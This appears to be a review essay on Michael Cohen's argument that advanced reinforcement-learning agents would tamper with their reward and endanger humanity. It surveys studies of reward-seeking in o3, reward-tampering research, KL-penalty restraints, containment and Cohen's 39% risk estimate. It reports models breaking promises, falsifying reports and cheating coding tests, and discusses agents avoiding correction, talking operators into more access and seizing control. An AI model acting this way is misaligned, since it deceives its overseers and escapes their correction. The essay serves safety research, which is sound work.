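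He gives two other reasons for thinking reward-seeking is more likely than he once did. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs always chase reward, and then act that way. He also now thinks it is easier to give a language model a chosen goal than he believed in 2022, and that goal could be reward. He still predicts that RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, he says, a published result would have to show a system that chooses more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it, and the system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

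The last condition makes this test stricter than his own 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only the preference. A system could therefore meet that definition without disproving the prediction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence about its motives. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of saying "do well", a repetition of something the model read, a step towards another goal, or a real desire for reward. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its o3 model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during RL aimed at improving its capabilities. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post that questions this reading of the transcripts, quotes the researchers' own caution that such reasoning "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental" (for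 its own sake rather than as a way to get something else).

A more direct test is to change what the model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and see whether its behaviour changes too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in its RL, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, so they contained no behaviour for the model to imitate.

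Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

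The researchers also ran the method on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the RL run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other three against each other, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The method also detected a difference in two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 against 2.

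This is the best evidence so far against the idea that RL leaves models indifferent to reward. The 9% figure matters more than the 87%, because the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. It then kept its promise 91% of the time and left the coding task undone, although it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. That looks a lot like choosing reward over the task.

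This evidence does not meet Turner's test, because the model did not try to influence the grader and the two honesty tests are not a diverse set of tasks. One could also argue that honesty was the real task. The rise over training comes from a single RL run, mostly on short programming problems, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same team, states that all the results fit both terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. The team thinks current models mostly try to please the grader without ulterior motives. To test this, they suggest changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that pleases graders only as a means to those goals should stop once it believes they have no such power, whereas the agent in the 2022 argument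 would continue because it wants the reward itself.

Behaviour outside the laboratory is no easier to interpret. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a security incident involving OpenAI agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how their scorer worked. An agent might want to know this because it wants a high score, because it wants to pass its task, or because passing would serve some other end. Some of the agents also risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the group, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own reward.

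## Reward tampering research and the other five assumptions

An agent that wants reward still needs a reason to interfere with the mechanism that delivers it, and researchers studied such reasons long before 2022. In 1954 Olds and Milner gave rats a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. The rats became so addicted to pressing it that they forgot to eat and sleep. AI researchers call similar behaviour in machines wireheading.

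Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward tampering in AI, in 2007, when he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box" that an agent could build around itself to control all the inputs to its reward mechanism.

This earlier work mostly starts with an agent that already wants a high number. In his essay, Cohen grants that past discussions assumed an RL agent would consider only the reward-signal model, and that his critics are right to find this unlikely. The agent in the 2022 argument is initially unsure which model is true, which gives it a reason to run a test. This starting point is more believable, but the argument must also assume that the agent would lose little by running the test and is rational about what it could learn.

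### Changing the reward function or fooling it

The fullest treatment of reward tampering before 2022 is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues at DeepMind. It separates two kinds of tampering. In the first, an agent changes the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or corrupts the feedback that people use to train it. In the second, the agent leaves the program alone and feeds it false information, like a self-driving car that uses a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination. Putting paper in front of the camera is tampering of the second kind.

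Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Stepping on some tiles changes the reward function, so that a rock can earn +1 instead of −1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both objects worth +1 and collects everything.

The remedy for reward tampering, which goes back to Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score every predicted future with its current reward function. If a rock currently earns −1, a plan to change the function and then collect three rocks scores −3, so the agent has no reason to carry it out. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports a simple experiment in which a standard agent soon learned to tamper and an agent with this remedy did not. The standard agent recorded more reward but did worse at collecting diamonds.

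Suppose the current reward function wrongly rewards collecting rocks until the user corrects it. An agent that foresees the correction will avoid the user, because it would stop collecting rocks afterward. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to prevent or cause a correction.

For false inputs, they recommend Bill Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from what the agent believes about the world rather than from what its sensors show. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens knows there is no diamond, so it gains nothing. The method needs a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

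Cohen rejects both halves of this in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for model-based planners. If the planner already has the function, it doesn't need to learn a model of it, so its model of the world doesn't include the possibility that its actions could change the function. But Everitt and colleagues recommend more or less this design, a planner that scores futures with a function it already has. They worry about agents that learn from a stream of rewards, which can discover that tampering increases those rewards.

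He objects that the second remedy works only in a known environment, so the designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. This is overstated, since Everitt and colleagues explicitly discuss unknown environments and learned models. But someone still has to specify which of the agent's beliefs count as success. If people train the reward function to do this using cases in which the box and the camera always agree, it may again fail to distinguish the two.

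Hutter co-wrote both papers, and they are compatible. The 2021 paper shows that, if its assumptions hold, certain designs would remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward. The 2022 argument is about agents without such a design.

### Agents that stay close to human behaviour

Cohen was least sure of Assumption 2, that an advanced agent will rationally weigh the costs and benefits of learning. He gave a 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the argument's assumptions.

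His own counterexample is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it still finds plausible. In the earlier example, the box shows 0.6 and 1,000 steps remain. Leaving the camera alone earns a total reward of 600 under either model. Covering it earns about 1,000 if the reward-signal model is true, but 599.4 if the intended-goal model is true, because the test wastes one step. The pessimistic agent compares the two worst cases, 600 and 599.4, and leaves the camera alone, although covering it has a much higher expected reward.

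A more common way to restrain an agent is to penalise it for departing from a base policy, usually a model trained to predict human text. The penalty is normally the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour gives, on average, that the agent is acting rather than the base policy. If the base policy would do something one time in 22,000, an agent that always does it receives a penalty of about 10 units, called nats. If the base policy would never do it, the penalty is infinite, which seems to rule out inhuman actions.

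*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed how keeping an agent close to a base policy can fail. The base policy only imitates people, and in an unfamiliar situation a careful imitator can't rule out every action that people would never take.

Their proof uses an ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how people act, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Before that event, the data fit both equally well, as with the box and the camera. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the learner must give it at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An RL agent can wait for the event and then do what the second hypothesis predicts, for a total KL penalty of at most about 20 ×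 ln 2 ≈ 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

The team also tried a weaker version of this on a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and got reward when a student's replies sounded positive. Allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching about 89% of the time. This is bad teaching but far from a catastrophe, and the experiment leaves part of the theory untested because silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward.

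Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base policy with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives a person a 0.7 probability of turning left and 0.3 of turning right, and another gives 0.5 for each, the imitator uses 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. With high probability, an agent kept close to this imitator is at least as close to the people the imitator learned from. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator in practice.

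Cohen expected in 2022 that developers would restrain their agents less as RL got stronger, and some have done so. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models, dropped the KL penalty because such models move far from their starting point during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty but periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the model, so the penalty no longer limits how far the model can move from the original.

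A stronger penalty can also reduce accuracy. In one set of experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% because the stronger penalty kept the model close to a base model that training would otherwise have improved. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the KL penalty as the most common protection for reward models trained on human feedback. For these reasons, it is unwise to count on developers violating Assumption 2 by accident.

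Imitation learning without any reward looks safer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. A commenter objected that nobody has data on what people would do with sudden, total power. That is true, and some people would surely become tyrants, but tyrants usually want to keep the people they rule alive.

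Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, one of which is that "do this optimally" may be simpler to learn than "do this as a human would". They reply that a model which predicts human behaviour almost everywhere and optimal behaviour in a few special contexts would be "curiously cumbersome". The 2024 proof relies on very similar hypotheses, but this doesn't contradict their reply. Such hypotheses are improbable, so a pure imitator would rarely act on one, whereas an RL agent has a reason to seek them out.

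### Small worlds, short horizons and sealed rooms

Assumption 3 fails for an agent that models only a chessboard, and some valuable tasks are almost as narrow. Cohen's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. If the most capable agents all worked on problems like these, they might never seriously consider the reward-signal model.

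Cohen doubted that this would last. People choose such problems because they can see how a solution would help in the real world, and a very advanced agent could make that choice itself. Its operators would then gain little by confining it to a small world. He also expected developers to build agents on top of pretrained models of the world. Agents built on language models fit that expectation, since their training text is full of references to computers and cameras. He gave a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of agents.

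Assumption 4, that the agent can run the test without giving up much reward, fails most obviously for a short-sighted agent. After the 2022 article came out, Cohen noticed that it also fails for an agent that stops seeing its rewards and knows this. Such an agent still tries to maximise the reward it would have received, but it cannot test which model is right, so its best plan is to satisfy both. With the magic box, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and also devote vast resources to making the world good.

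Cohen admitted that he should have listed the possibility of a test as a separate assumption, but excused himself "on a technicality", since the cost of an impossible test can be called infinite. His favourite design in which the agent can't run the test comes from Everitt's thesis. The agent estimates what rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Since that policy never covers the camera, the agent never learns which model is right. Such an agent can't keep improving its understanding of its goal, and Cohen expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason. A language model that gets no further training after release is partly like this agent, although it could have run the test during training.

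Assumption 5 is that an agent can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out. Physical containment is the best hope of making it false. Cohen thinks his sealed room, with tripwires that end the session if anything threatens the seal, might allow a theoretical argument that the agent can't interfere with its reward. He gave only a 15% chance that the assumption fails for at least 10% of agents, partly because such a room would be very hard to set up.

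Containment is much weaker when it relies on a person to refuse the AI's requests. Cohen cites a role-playing experiment from 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played an AI asking its operator for more access to the outside world. Two of the three operators agreed, although they had believed nothing he said would sway them. Three people are a very small sample, but the experiment shows why Cohen wants to seal the operator in as well.

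Assumption 6 fails if the agent isn't capable enough to beat people. Cohen's definition of a sufficiently advanced agent nearly rules this out, so he gave a 5% chance that the assumption fails for even 1% of such agents. He counts separately the possibility that nobody ever builds such an agent.

### From intervention to catastrophe

A commenter on Cohen's essay followed the argument up to the point where the agent interferes with its reward, but didn't see how catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone. It doesn't follow automatically, because an agent could cover its camera and do nothing else. The argument also needs a reason to think more security would be worth the effort to the agent.

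Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, and a precaution would cut its risk of losing all future reward by 0.0001. With a million steps to go, the precaution is worth 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 units of reward. With ten steps to go, it is worth 0.001. If the precaution requires giving up one unit of reward, the agent takes it with a million steps left but not with ten. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on a long horizon.

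A long horizon isn't enough to make the agent move against people if doing so is itself dangerous. Suppose that moving against them has a 1% chance of getting the agent switched off for good. The agent with a million steps to go would then expect to lose 10,000 units to gain 100, and a longer horizon would multiply both numbers. It would do better to leave people alone, unless they were likely to discover the tampering and switch it off anyway. So the agent has reason to act only if it has a very high chance of winning or a poor chance of surviving otherwise. Assumption 6 says only that it is "likely" to win. Cohen's point that people would shut down a machine that had stopped working helps the argument, but it is a further claim about how people behave.

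### How Cohen reached 39%

Cohen took the Future Fund, which offered the essay prize, to be asking how likely AI is ever to cause an existential catastrophe if somebody deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The figure is therefore not a forecast of catastrophe by 2070. He listed the ways humanity might survive and gave each a deliberately generous probability.

| Route to survival | Probability |
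|---|---|
| Governments outlaw dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group or a small alliance stops everyone else, using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| Such a group does it with a very advanced AI that it has built safely | 13% |
| Almost nobody ever runs such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Every carelessly run agent happens to violate an assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

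He added the probabilities of the routes to survival as if no two could occur together, which gives the highest possible chance of survival and leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. His 40% doubt about Assumption 2 isn't in the total because one dangerous agent is enough for catastrophe, and even if 40% of careless developers happen to build safe agents, the other 60% still build dangerous ones.

Almost four fifths of the survival probability comes from the first three routes, which depend on politics and force, subjects the 2022 argument barely addresses. Cohen also makes no allowance in the total for a mistake in the argument. He writes that if none of the routes comes about, then "as the paper shows, we would not survive this." If there were a 20% chance of surviving even then, because of some flaw in the reasoning, the risk of extinction would be 0.39 × 0.8, or about 31%, which is below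 the 35% in his title. But Cohen left out other ways advanced AI might kill everyone, and including them would raise the figure.

Readers found some of the inputs strange. To estimate the chance of a worldwide ban, Cohen assigned probabilities to individual jurisdictions, including 60% for the US and 90% for the EU. He also gave a 50% chance that Schmidhuber would either find nowhere he wanted to live that allowed him to work on dangerously advanced AI, or retire before he could make it. One reader thought this nearly contradicted the EU figure, because it seemed to imply that Schmidhuber was likely to succeed within about 20 years. Cohen answered that the item was about what the law would allow, not whether Schmidhuber would succeed, and that the numbers were generous and not his real beliefs. This removes the contradiction but makes the estimates hard to debate, since Cohen doesn't hold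 them himself.

Another reader said it wasn't clear how the numbers fitted together and asked for a spreadsheet. A third welcomed the structure. Many such estimates multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Cohen instead assumes a catastrophe unless something prevents it, so if he overlooked a way to prevent it, his figure would be too high.

### The appeal to peer review

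Cohen had told readers that the 2022 article was worth their time because professional computer scientists had "certified" it as valid. Several commenters disliked this claim more than anything in the argument. One called it misleading and said it made him doubt the quality of what followed. Cohen replied that reviewers can make mistakes but that peer review aims to certify validity, and he offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists.

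His opponent declined, comparing the survey to asking members of a religion whether they are more virtuous than outsiders. He argued that journals rarely retract papers although reviewers must often miss errors, that reviewers seldom check code, and that authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Cohen said that none of this shows reviewers don't care about validity. Reviewers probably do care about it, but they probably also miss errors often, as his opponent argued.

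Peer review is some evidence that the 2022 argument has no obvious flaw, but it doesn't support the 39% figure, because the probabilities appeared only in the essay. A commenter pointed out that the essay's title might lead readers to think otherwise and recommended wording such as "building on" a peer-reviewed argument. Cohen changed the wording to "mostly based on".
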